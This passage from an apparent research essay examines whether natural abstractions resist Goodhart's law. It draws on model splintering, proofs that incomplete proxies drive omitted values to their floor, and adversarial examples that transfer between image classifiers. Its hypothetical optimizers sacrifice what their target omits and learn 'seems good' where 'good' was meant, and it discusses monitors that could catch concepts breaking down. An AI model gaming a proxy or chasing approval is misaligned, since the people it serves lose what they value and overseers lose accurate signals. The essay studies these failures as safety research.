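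An identity in *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows what the cut does to Alice's latent. For any latent over any two parts,

$$I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) \;=\; I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The terms on the left are the two redundancy errors, in their weaker, stochastic form. The last term on the right is the mediation error, which can't be negative, so the redundancy errors add up to at least the information the latent contains minus the information the parts share. While the cable works, the file contains a million bits and the two ends share a million bits, so the errors can be zero. After the cut, the ends share nothing, and the errors add up to a million bits.

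### Proposed repairs

Wentworth and Lorell considered three ways around the counterexample. One is to replace KL divergence with another measure of closeness, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds 1 bit. For Alice and Bob it is almost exactly 1 bit, so by that measure they disagree about as much as two agents can. But Wentworth and Lorell wanted to connect their theory to thermodynamics, and KL divergence suits that better.

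They also suggested requiring agents to use a more robust latent, which an agent can build by redrawing each end of the cable at random from its distribution given the other end. Alice's redrawn latent is nearly always a copy of the file, with a tiny chance of noise, and Bob's is nearly always noise, with a tiny chance of a copy. Because Alice and Bob expect different values, the two latents still differ by about a million bits in the information they usually provide. But once Alice and Bob learn a particular value of the latent, their distributions over the two ends differ by only about 100 bits.

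More generally, suppose the agents' distributions over $n$ parts have a KL divergence of $D$. Redrawing one part adds at most another $D$, so the agents' joint distributions over the parts and the redrawn latents differ by at most $(n+1)D$. Wentworth and Lorell added a bound of this kind to the post a month later and called it mediocre because it grows with the number of parts. The bound has a more serious limit for optimization. If Alice had given a broken cable no chance, the divergence from Bob's distribution to Alice's would be infinite, and so would the bound. The same problem arises when a search finds a regime nobody had thought of.

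The remaining suggestion was to assume one true distribution and have both agents look for latents that are natural over it. That removes the disagreement between the agents, but an optimizer that cuts the cable changes the true distribution.

One reader questioned whether the counterexample reveals a flaw, because a small amount of evidence sometimes should replace one set of concepts with another. For example, a short paper that reports a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. *Minimal motivation of natural latents*, which treats tiny mixtures as the main remaining loophole in the argument for natural latents, also points out that the agents could in principle settle their difference by experiment. These answers work for Alice and Bob, but they don't help a designer who has told a system to maximize something about Alice's latent, because learning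 that the cable is broken doesn't show what the system should maximize now.

Another repair is to require in advance that a latent stay natural when the mix of cases changes. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves that a latent is approximately natural within each regime if its errors stay the same, to a first approximation, when the mix shifts slightly. The guarantee is again weak for regimes with a tiny share. A reader gave the example of a collection that is 99% red cars and 1% red apples. A latent that fits this collection is roughly "car", but if it must also work as the share of apples rises, only redness is left. This seems the most useful of the repairs for choosing a concept to optimize, since it discards whatever depends on the current mix. However, someone has to list the regimes first, including those that a search will create.

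### Has later work settled the problem?

The 2025 theorems don't settle this question, because Wentworth and Lorell still assume that the agents agree exactly about the observed parts. Wentworth has confirmed that the theorems don't always hold if that assumption is slightly wrong. The computer-checked proof of August 2026 compares two kinds of latent over a single distribution, so it doesn't cover agents whose distributions differ.

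Wentworth has suggested that another version of the theory partly avoids the difficulty. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. Two idealized learners, a customer and a bartender, see the same drinks. Each looks for the shortest description that separates what the drinks have in common from the details of each one. If both find a natural latent, a short program can translate either latent into the other. The customer can then point at a drink, and the bartender can pour another of the kind the customer expects.

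No distribution appears in this theorem, so the learners can't disagree about one. But the theorem requires them to have seen the same drinks, and it doesn't cover drinks that neither has seen. The new drink matches the customer's expectations because the bartender combines the common description with random details. A bartender who instead searched billions of possible details for the cheapest drink that fits the description could serve one the customer would never have accepted.

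### A gas with no single temperature

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent, but the example only works for a gas at equilibrium. Suppose someone heats one end of a sealed, metre-long tube of air. If nothing stirs the air, the temperature difference takes more than an hour to fade. During that time, we can infer little about the hot end from a thermometer at the cold end.

Suppose the two ends of the heated tube can each be at any temperature within a 100-degree range, independently of each other, and that measuring the air at either end gives the temperature there to a tenth of a degree. Specifying the temperature at one end then takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10, bits. Measuring the air at the other end provides nearly all of those bits at equilibrium but none in the heated tube.

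Pressure differences, by contrast, travel at the speed of sound and cross the tube in about three milliseconds, so both ends soon have nearly the same pressure again. Heating the tube therefore breaks temperature as a natural latent but leaves pressure almost intact as one. An optimizer that heats the tube can easily fool someone who cares about temperature by making the two ends differ, but it can't fool someone who cares about pressure this way.

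Which latents are natural also depends on the timescale. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which some quantities stay fixed over a period while everything else gets scrambled, so the fixed quantities are a natural latent between the start and the end of the period. In a well-insulated tube, the temperature at every point stays nearly fixed over one second. Over several days, only the total energy stays nearly fixed, and it determines the single temperature that the whole tube ends up at. A designer who says "temperature" could mean the temperature at each point or this final temperature.

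Further from equilibrium, even one small region can lack a single temperature. In a working fluorescent lamp, the free electrons move about as fast as they would in a gas at 11,000 °C, while the glass is only warm to the touch. A program rewarded for high electron temperature could get a very high score from an ordinary office light. Its measurement would be accurate, but the electrons would not share a temperature with the atoms around them, as they normally do.

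This makes it harder to distinguish detection error from omission error, because the lamp has no single true value to compare a detector's output with.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, described this kind of failure in general terms in *Model splintering* (2020). People define goals within imperfect models of the world, and a goal that is clear within one model can become ambiguous when the model has to cover new situations. Armstrong calls this splintering and argues that many AI safety problems are cases of it.

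In Armstrong's formal version, a model consists of features, the situations it applies to, and probabilities that connect the features. A goal assigns values to combinations of features. When a better model replaces the old one, someone has to redefine the goal using the new model's features. If all the natural ways of doing so agree, the goal is preserved. If several reasonable versions disagree, it has splintered.

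Suppose the goal is to keep the air in the heated tube at 50 °C. At equilibrium, it makes no difference whether this means the average temperature, the temperature at the coldest point or the temperature at the end where someone has put their hand. But if one end is at 20 °C and the other is at 80 °C, the average can be 50 °C while the hand gets burned. We can't tell from the original goal which temperature its author would have chosen, because nobody had to choose before.

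Armstrong's account is broader than the theory of natural latents. It doesn't require conditional entropies, and it applies to concepts such as consent or honesty, for which nobody has identified separate observed parts. But it predicts less than that theory, which at least partly explains when a concept will splinter. On the theory of natural latents, a concept splinters when the parts that used to reveal the same value stop doing so. For the tube, this correctly predicts that temperature, but not pressure, will splinter.

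Together, the two accounts count against a strong version of the claim that natural abstractions resist Goodhart's law. Even a concept as natural as temperature, measured perfectly, can fail as a target once a search moves from the ordinary conditions that made it natural to extreme ones. Arbitrary features have no advantage here, since nothing keeps them coherent in new conditions either.

### Failure as a signal to stop

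Defenders of natural latents can reply that this kind of failure is measurable, so a system could check whether the conditions still hold and stop optimizing when they don't. Armstrong likewise suggests that an AI system should try to notice when its goal is splintering, and then act cautiously or ask people for guidance.

The check can work well for redundancy. The system can calculate the number of missing bits, $-\log_2 P(\Lambda \mid X_2)$, for the particular outcome it is considering, without waiting for a rare failure to show up in an average. In the event with probability $2^{-40}$, this comes to 1,000, which is hard to overlook. False alarms are also rare, because if the average is a billionth of a bit, at most one ordinary case in a billion can be missing a whole bit or more. This is an advantage of natural latents, since an arbitrary feature that only one channel reveals offers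 no such check.

But the check misses changes that affect both parts together, such as when a working cable carries the wrong file.

Mediation is harder to monitor because it is a property of many outcomes taken together. If Carol keeps a record with 512 heads in the first batch and 488 in the second, that record looks normal on its own. You can only see that the totals always come to 1,000 by comparing many such records. A system that makes one large, irreversible change to the world produces only one outcome, so there is nothing to compare it with.

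Someone also has to decide how much failure to tolerate, and the amount must be above zero. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example in which one random bit copies another, except that 1% of the time a fresh random bit replaces it. The two bits still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative quantity can be calculated with certainty from each bit alone. The essay calls this essentially the tiny-mixtures problem, although approximate latents can handle it here because a single bit limits how large the error can be.

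*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives the smallest errors that any latent can achieve for pairs of normally distributed measurements. As the correlation approaches 1, no latent can get the mediation error and both redundancy errors all below about a fifth of a bit. An alarm therefore has to compare the errors with their usual level, which differs between concepts.

People may also dismiss a correct alarm. Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw in a theorem from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). Wentworth and Lorell's numerical searches had already produced counterexamples in which almost all the probability was on one outcome, but they took these for numerical error. One of the two researchers who refuted the theorem also blamed the computer at first, and spent a full day looking for the bug. Some of the counterexamples depend on events with probabilities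 as small as $10^{-90}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic handles badly. If experts looking for flaws in their own theorem can dismiss a real counterexample, a monitoring system's operators could make the same mistake.

Stopping can also prevent useful outcomes, which often lie outside the conditions in which a concept is natural. Every heat engine needs a hot region and a cold one, so a system that stopped whenever its steam had no single temperature could never run a power station. Engineers instead switch to a finer concept, the temperature at each point, and state separately what they want at the boiler and at the condenser. They can detect the need for this switch by measuring a failure of redundancy, but they still have to decide what they want at each place.

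## Can a concept be natural and still leave out what matters?

A concept can stay natural under optimization and still be the wrong thing to optimize because it leaves out something that matters. Natural latents are prone to this because the redundancy condition excludes anything that appears in only one part of the world.

Suppose $X_1$ contains the records of a thousand patients with some disease, and $X_2$ contains the records of another thousand at a different hospital. A natural latent between the two can include the usual course of the disease and how often a treatment works, since these can be learned from either set of records. It can't include the penicillin allergy of one patient at the first hospital.

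To see why, let $D$ be any detail of $X_1$ about which $X_2$ reveals nothing. Then

$$I(\Lambda; D) \;\le\; I(\Lambda; D \mid X_2) \;\le\; H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \;\le\; e.$$

The first step holds because $D$ and $X_2$ are independent, and the second because a variable can't provide more information than it contains. The last step is Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition. If the redundancy error is 0.01 bits, the latent carries at most 0.01 bits about the detail, whereas specifying a yes-or-no fact with even odds takes one bit.

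The guarantee of translation depends on this omission. Another agent might use $X_2$ as its mediator, and nobody can work out the allergies of the first hospital's patients from the second hospital's records. But the omitted details can matter a great deal. Replacing every patient in the first hospital with a stranger while keeping the statistics the same wouldn't change the latent, but it would matter to the patients' families. A person's memories are a similar case, since most of them exist only in that person's head.

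Requiring redundancy also excludes facts that are spread over several parts. Whether a kidney suits a patient depends on both the donor and the recipient, so neither person's file reveals it alone. Even "dog" is excluded if the parts are atoms, because no single atom shows whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. One of the theory's developers has agreed that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. A possible replacement is to require that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the dog. The simplest version of this condition fails, because one can encode information so that any 2% of the parts reveal it and any smaller sample reveals nothing.

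### A perfect measurement of half the goal

Suppose a hospital has 10 hours of staff time for each patient. It spends $s$ hours on standard treatment, which is the same for everyone, and $d$ hours on the details of the particular case. Each extra hour of either kind does less good than the one before, so let the value to the patient be

$$V = \ln s + \ln d, \qquad s + d = 10.$$

Standard treatment is what the records of different wards have in common, so suppose the hospital tells a program to maximize a concept that includes only $s$.

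| Standard treatment, $s$ | Individual details, $d$ | Value, $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the hospital starts with one hour of standard treatment, the program does good until treatment reaches five hours. By nine hours it has undone all the improvement, and after that the value falls without limit. The program measures $s$ perfectly throughout, so there is no detection error.

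A crude measure of the whole goal would be much safer. If a detector of $V$ were never wrong by more than 0.5, the bound from the first section would guarantee a value of at least $3.22 - 2 \times 0.5 = 2.22$, however hard the program searched.

The harm here comes from a target that gives $d$ no weight. Missing information isn't the cause, since anyone who knows $s$ can subtract it from 10 to get $d$.

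### When an omission is certain to do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this kind of loss is unavoidable. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U$ is continuous and rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. A robot gets a proxy that depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those. It then changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

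Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

The floor may still be acceptable. If the law guaranteed each patient four hours of individual attention, the worst outcome in the hospital example would be $\ln 6 + \ln 4 = 3.18$, almost as good as the best.

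The second theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome is as bad as one likes:

- For every level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

If the first condition holds, then for any $u$, any such proxy and any omitted attribute, a low enough floor guarantees that utility ends up at or below $u$ when the proxy converges to its highest possible value. This result doesn't depend on how the robot optimizes. If the first condition fails, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

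The hospital example behaves the same way, although the theorem strictly requires a utility that is also defined for negative amounts, which logarithms are not. If the value were $s + d$, the first condition would fail. Trading an hour of one kind for an hour of the other would leave the value unchanged, so a program that maximized $s$ could do no harm by shifting hours. The theorem therefore depends on diminishing returns or something similar, which seems realistic for most things people value.

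Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed that recommends content. The feed has four valuable attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Its total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, full optimization gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. The feed starts out diverse and healthy. As the robot optimizes the proxy, the total value rises at first and later falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

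One of the two remedies they describe is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility, but the robot would have to protect attributes that nobody had listed.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. In the hospital example, the program would raise $s$ from one hour to five and then stop. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere when they revise its objective. An incomplete natural concept can therefore be a good target for a while, as long as someone monitors what it leaves out.

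### "Good" and "seems good"

Even if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is bad" may be just as natural. Banks, shops and the police all need a concept of a counterfeit note, and an alien who used money would need one too. "Seems good", which covers both the genuine cases and the fakes, may be just as natural as well. If so, naturalness gives a designer no reason to expect that a network has learned "good" rather than one of the other two.

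Training on people's judgements favours the concept "seems good" over "good". If 1% of the things people judge to be good only seem good, then "seems good" fits every judgement and "good" fits 99% of them. In an earlier example, a learner abandoned the intended concept only after about 12,000 judgements, because modelling people's mistakes took 1,000 extra bits. But a network that predicts people well probably already has a concept of what they approve of. If using that concept takes only 10 bits more than using "good", the learner switches to it after about 120 judgements.

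A reader put this objection to Wentworth and added that a network would have several such concepts, one for each group whose opinions it predicts. This makes it even more likely that one of them fits the data better than "good" does. Wentworth basically agreed. He said this problem was why he expected alignment by default would most likely fail even if natural abstractions exist, and that it was the source of his 10–20% estimate.

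The same reader suggested temporarily removing the network's concepts of what people say about values, which might be easier to identify than the values themselves. Another idea is that training may attach the goal to "good" if that concept is much more active than "seems good but is bad", because training changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the neuron that feeds it. This is a guess about which concept is more active, and "seems good" might be more active than either.

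Better data can help, such as exposed frauds and discredited treatments, which people know seemed good but were bad. Training a network on enough of these cases favours learning "good" over "seems good". But the cases cover only the deceptions that people have uncovered, and a strong search for approval may find others. The objection therefore still holds. It also weakens the case for sparsity, because "seems good" is a concept close to "good" that many learners would find.

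### Concepts with equal information

The theorems treat two latents that carry the same information as interchangeable. This is harmless for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it may not be for concepts that depend on how people think.

Suppose that in every case a judge has decided, the parties had signed the contract if and only if both had freely agreed to it. "Signed" and "freely agreed" then carry the same information about those cases, so as latents they are interchangeable. If someone now brings in a contract that was signed at gunpoint, and so not freely agreed to, the judge has to reflect on which of the two mattered all along, because the past cases don't contain the answer.

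The same difficulty arises for the popular proposal that AI systems should aim for what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Two models of human thought could agree on everything people have done so far but predict different conclusions after a century of reflection. One critic of natural latents doubts that equal information is enough to determine how such a concept applies far from familiar cases.

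The reply is that a system may not need a concept of people's final conclusions. It might only need to understand a more concrete request the way researchers do, such as a request to start a physical simulation from the state of the Earth at a particular moment. The critic agreed that this seemed much more tractable. The objection still applies to anyone who hopes to find finished human values in a latent, but it is much weaker if the latent only has to identify what to copy. The copy would then have to include the details that shared summaries omit, such as people's memories.

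### Are human values natural?

Wentworth thinks the things people care about (the "inputs" to human values) are natural, but he is agnostic about whether the values themselves are. People want actual forests to exist, not just the experience of seeing one, but "forest" is also a way a mind divides up the world. If many minds divide it up the same way, an AI system can find what people mean.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that people's values are expressed in their own high-level concepts, so an AI system has to learn those concepts to learn the values. The system also has to build its own goals from them, which takes more than tracking what humans mean by their words. On this view, natural concepts are necessary for a good target but not guaranteed to be sufficient.

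Whether human values are natural depends partly on what "natural" means. One commenter compared a sphere with the shape of a human body. Most civilizations would come up with the concept of a sphere. Hardly any would arrive at the human shape on their own, but any that dealt with humans would soon have a shorthand for it. The commenter thought human values are probably natural only in this second sense, and that even then there are several valid ways to describe one person's values and to combine those of many people. Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural than human values as a whole, though perhaps only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

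Looking for what is redundant across many people's values may pick out something other than their values. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth describes goodness as the messages that people spread about what others should value. He thinks a person's values show in what they yearn for when they imagine it, though he isn't sure that values are a single thing. People get the same messages from parents, teachers, books and films, so the messages are highly redundant, while many desires are not. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a twelve-year-old who likes to arrange her pillows a certain way before falling asleep and has never told anyone. A summary of what people have in common would leave out this desire.

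This is also a problem for the minimal summary of human values proposed in *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*. When a commenter asked what the summary could be used for, the author repeated that it would be a safe target but gave no argument. The hospital example suggests it would be unsafe, because a target that includes only what is shared lets a search sacrifice everything else.

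Marklund and colleagues argue that a fixed objective based on outcomes would need an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences to be safe for a very capable agent, which is another reason to distrust a short summary. If a system's only source of information about those preferences is a message of $k$ bits, its objective can contain at most $k$ bits about them. A system that has already learned what people care about by observing them might need only a short pointer, which is the main attraction of natural concepts. But the pointer has to lead to something much more detailed than a minimal summary.

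### Details at other scales

Different latents are natural over different parts of the world, so a detail left out at one scale may be kept at another. The general features of cats are natural over all cats. One cat's genome is not, but it is natural over that cat's cells, because nearly all of them contain a copy. Blood from either arm can likewise show that a patient has antibodies to penicillin. A memory of a wedding is natural over time, because someone who remembers it one day usually still remembers it a few days later.

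This largely answers the complaint that natural latents lose information. A system that tracked them at every scale could keep both the allergy and the memory. It would lose mainly information that leaves no trace elsewhere, such as a thought that someone immediately forgets.

However, the system would then have an enormous number of latents, and naturalness alone wouldn't show which matter. A critic pointed out that what cats around the world have in common may not be what matters most about them, and that a mouse must always avoid the particular cat in front of it. The reply was that latents covering more of the world are more likely to be relevant by default, and that an agent can override that default when it knows what is nearby. This rule is sensible for prediction, but using it to choose goals would put the standard treatment ahead of the individual patient, which is the mistake in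 the hospital example.

### Exchange rates between natural concepts

Even if a designer lists every natural concept that people care about, at every scale, the target must still specify how much of one to give up for another. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, in response to Neth, who pointed out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered only proxies with missing attributes. Like human values, Cross and colleagues' proxies include every attribute and increase with each one, but they trade attributes off at different rates.

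In the hospital example, a proxy of this kind is $a \ln s + \ln d$, where the correct weight is $a = 1$. The program then chooses $s = 10a/(a+1)$. Doubling the weight to $a = 2$ lowers the value by only 0.12, to 3.10. With $a = 9$ the value falls to 2.20. With $a = 999$ the program chooses $s = 9.99$, the same disastrous outcome it reached when the target left out $d$ altogether.

Cross and colleagues prove a general version for worlds in which the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit. A proxy that includes every attribute can drive human value down to a given level if and only if some outcome on the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, is at least that bad. In their example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet some weightings lead it to give up satisfaction completely to serve more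 meals.

The theorem shows that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. That likelihood depends on which proxies training favours, and naturalness might rule some of them out. In another of the paper's models, the harmful proxy matches human values almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst possible outcome. Cross and colleagues expect natural proxies to be well aligned in that model if training enforces a close match. A wrong exchange rate is harder to rule out, because $999 \ln s + \ln d$ is as smooth as the correct formula and nearly as simple. If Wentworth is right that the inputs are natural, a system would learn the right $s$ and $d$, but it could still learn the wrong weights.

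## Do models that share features also share mistakes?

If the argument from convergence is right, independently trained networks should make different mistakes with a shared concept, so an attack that fools one network should rarely fool another. The ring attack worked against several Go programs, but there are few strong Go programs, and they all learn in much the same way. Image classifiers allow a larger test because researchers can train dozens of them, search for images that fool one, and count how many others the same images fool.

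These images are adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model misjudge them. If each colour value in a photograph of a dog changes by at most 8 levels out of 255, people still see a dog, but an ordinary classifier may label it a frog. An attack transfers when an example made against one model also fools another.

### Is an optimizer an adversary?

Some critics doubt that adversarial examples reveal much about Goodhart's law. They argue that an attacker looks for inputs the model gets wrong, but a system that maximizes a learned concept looks for inputs with a high score, and the model may be right about those. An attacker also usually has to start from a given photograph, whereas an optimizer may have a wide choice of outcomes, including some that people have already approved.

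The critics add that it is unreasonable to expect complete resistance. Suppose one yes-or-no classifier is right 99% of the time and another is right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the first is wrong about ten times out of eleven, so anyone who has the second can find mistakes in the first by looking for disagreements, and only a perfect classifier would be safe from this.

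The main reply is that a search selects for errors whatever its purpose. An attacker who can make only tiny changes can't alter the true amount of the concept in an image, so any gain in the score must come from detection error. An optimizer can increase either the true amount or the error, and both count equally toward the score. If a program can raise the tree score by painting convincing foliage or by shifting every pixel one level, gradient ascent will mostly shift the pixels, because that raises the score faster. Adversarial examples therefore measure how small a change can produce a large error. Whether an optimizer would exploit that error also depends on how hard it is to produce the concept itself.

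Another objection is that capable agents don't search through every possible plan for the one with the highest score. Someone who wants diamonds learns to study geology, because geology has led to diamonds before. They have no reason to look for objects that their idea of a diamond would wrongly include. Defenders of the comparison reply that many designs for learning agents have one part that proposes actions and another that scores them, so a proposal that gets a high score because of a flaw in the scoring is chosen. If people correct the scoring each time this happens in training, the agent may still make odd proposals, and the scoring will have new flaws in new situations.

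This dispute probably has no general answer, because the relevance of adversarial examples depends on how the agent plans. They are clearly relevant to systems that search widely and pick the highest-scoring option, as in best-of-$n$ sampling or gradient ascent. They are weaker evidence about an agent that mostly repeats methods people have tested.

### Useful but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns that help a network classify ordinary photographs. Researchers had long tended to regard adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the huge number of possible images or by chance patterns in the training data.

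They consider two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

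Fragile features (Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust) meet the first condition but not the second.

A feature can be both very useful and very fragile, as an idealized example shows. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consist of 3,072 colour values. Suppose that cat pictures are on average one level brighter than normal at half of these positions and one level darker at the other half, while dog pictures have the reverse pattern. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels hides the pattern at any single position. But a detector can average the deviations from normal at all 3,072 positions, flipping the sign where cats are darker. This reduces the noise to $20/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.36$ levels, and the detector is right 99.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every value in a cat picture two levels against the pattern, the expected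 average goes from $+1$ to $-1$ and the detector is wrong 99.7% of the time.

In this example, the label is nearly a natural latent between the left and right halves of the picture. The halves are independent given the label, and either half alone reveals the label 97.5% of the time. This doesn't protect the detector, because the attacker can alter both halves at once.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took a photograph, say of a dog, picked a new class at random, say "frog", and altered the photograph slightly until a trained network classified it as a frog. They then labelled it "frog", although people would still see a dog. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. In a stricter version, they always replaced a given class with the same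 new one, so that every dog was labelled "frog", for example.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the random version, the alterations may leak a little visible information about the new class, which could help the network beat that score. The stricter version rules out this explanation, because a network that had learned the visible features of dogs would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero.

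The second network learned from the patterns that had fooled the first one, and those patterns helped it recognise real photographs. The patterns are therefore regularities in the data that other networks can learn too, rather than quirks of the first network. But the alterations show that an attacker can easily fake them, so networks can share a feature that isn't robust.

This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks that rely on the same fragile pattern will both fail when someone reverses it. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on images altered using one network, a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

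A defender of natural abstractions can answer that these patterns may be artifacts of particular cameras or of image compression, which the networks share only because they were trained on the same photographs. If so, a designer can't identify the natural features just by checking which ones several networks share. Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

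### Shared and model-specific mistakes

Only some adversarial examples exploit shared features. To separate these from the rest, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points. They attacked the original network and measured how far the attack moved the copies' average prediction, then compared that shift with the difference in average prediction between real photographs of the two classes. If the shift was less than a tenth of that difference, we can count the mistake as specific to the original network.

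The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a standard network and for one trained on adversarial examples so that it resists them (adversarial training).

| Largest change (levels out of 255) | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: model-specific share of successful attacks | Adversarially trained: accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained: model-specific share of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
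| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

These results partly support the argument from convergence. Most mistakes caused by the smallest changes are model-specific, so shared features are somewhat harder to exploit. But the advantage is small. In the standard network, a change of three levels fools the classifier on almost every image, and most of the resulting mistakes are shared. At eight levels, nearly all are shared. Crawford and colleagues suggest that this is because predictive features shape the network during training, so an attack that follows the network's gradients tends to find them.

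Model-specific mistakes are also easier to catch. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered images, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Examples designed not to fool the copies went back to the correct label 86% of the time. A developer could therefore remove many model-specific mistakes without a second network, but this check would miss most of the shared ones.

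Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment. With ordinary adversarial examples, accuracy was 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for fixed labels, similar to the original results. With examples that didn't fool the copies, accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance, so a network learns almost nothing about real photographs from mistakes peculiar to another network.

Reducing model-specific mistakes doesn't make shared features harder to manipulate. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours networks that still work when their weights change slightly, cut the model-specific share of mistakes at one level from 64% to 28%. But an attacker could still manipulate shared features with a change of only about 3 levels, the same as for a standard network. Adversarial training raised the required change to about 13 levels.

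### Changing the input or the representation

Two networks can compute exactly the same thing and store it differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used this fact to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. In their linear model, one network represents an input as a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and computes its output with weights $w$. The other scrambles the list with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts its weights to compensate:

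$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so attacks on the input transfer perfectly between them. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ to each network's internal representation, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which are usually different. For example, suppose both networks output the amount of bark in a picture, but the first stores the amount of bark followed by the amount of sky, and the second stores them in the opposite order. Adding 1 to the first stored number raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged.

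If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the most damaging change of its size, the effect on the second network is on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large as on the first. With $H = 512$, this is about 3.5%, and half the time the effect is in the opposite direction.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten ResNet18 classifiers with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single change that would make networks assign them all to another chosen class. When they changed the images, the attack worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search. When they changed the activity of an inner layer, the attack worked on the attacked networks but rarely on the others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations had not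 yet diverged much there. Attacking seven networks at once instead of one didn't noticeably improve transfer to other networks.

This test favours transfer, because the networks had the same architecture and training data, and Gupta and colleagues allowed large changes to the images. The contrast between inputs and inner layers is still informative. A system that pursues a goal by changing the world changes every network's input, so a second network may repeat the first one's mistake. If a system instead gets a high score by shifting the internal activity that a detector reads, there is no reason to expect a separately trained network to make that mistake on the same input. A second network is therefore a much better safeguard against shifts in internal activity than against changes to the world.

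### Transfer across architectures

A stronger test of convergence compares networks with different designs. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet together with an attacker, then tested the resulting images on four other ResNets and four vision transformers. The attack fooled the original network on 2,336 of 9,085 CIFAR-10 images. The other ResNets also misclassified 82–91% of those 2,336 images, and the transformers misclassified 73–81%.

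These figures overstate how closely the networks' mistakes agree, for two reasons. First, the other networks were easier to fool than the original. They misclassified 43–58% of all the altered images, including many that the original got right, so a good part of the overlap would have occurred by chance. Second, networks can be wrong in different ways. When a transformer and the original were both wrong, they gave different wrong labels 54–57% of the time. For the other ResNets, the figure was 37–48%.

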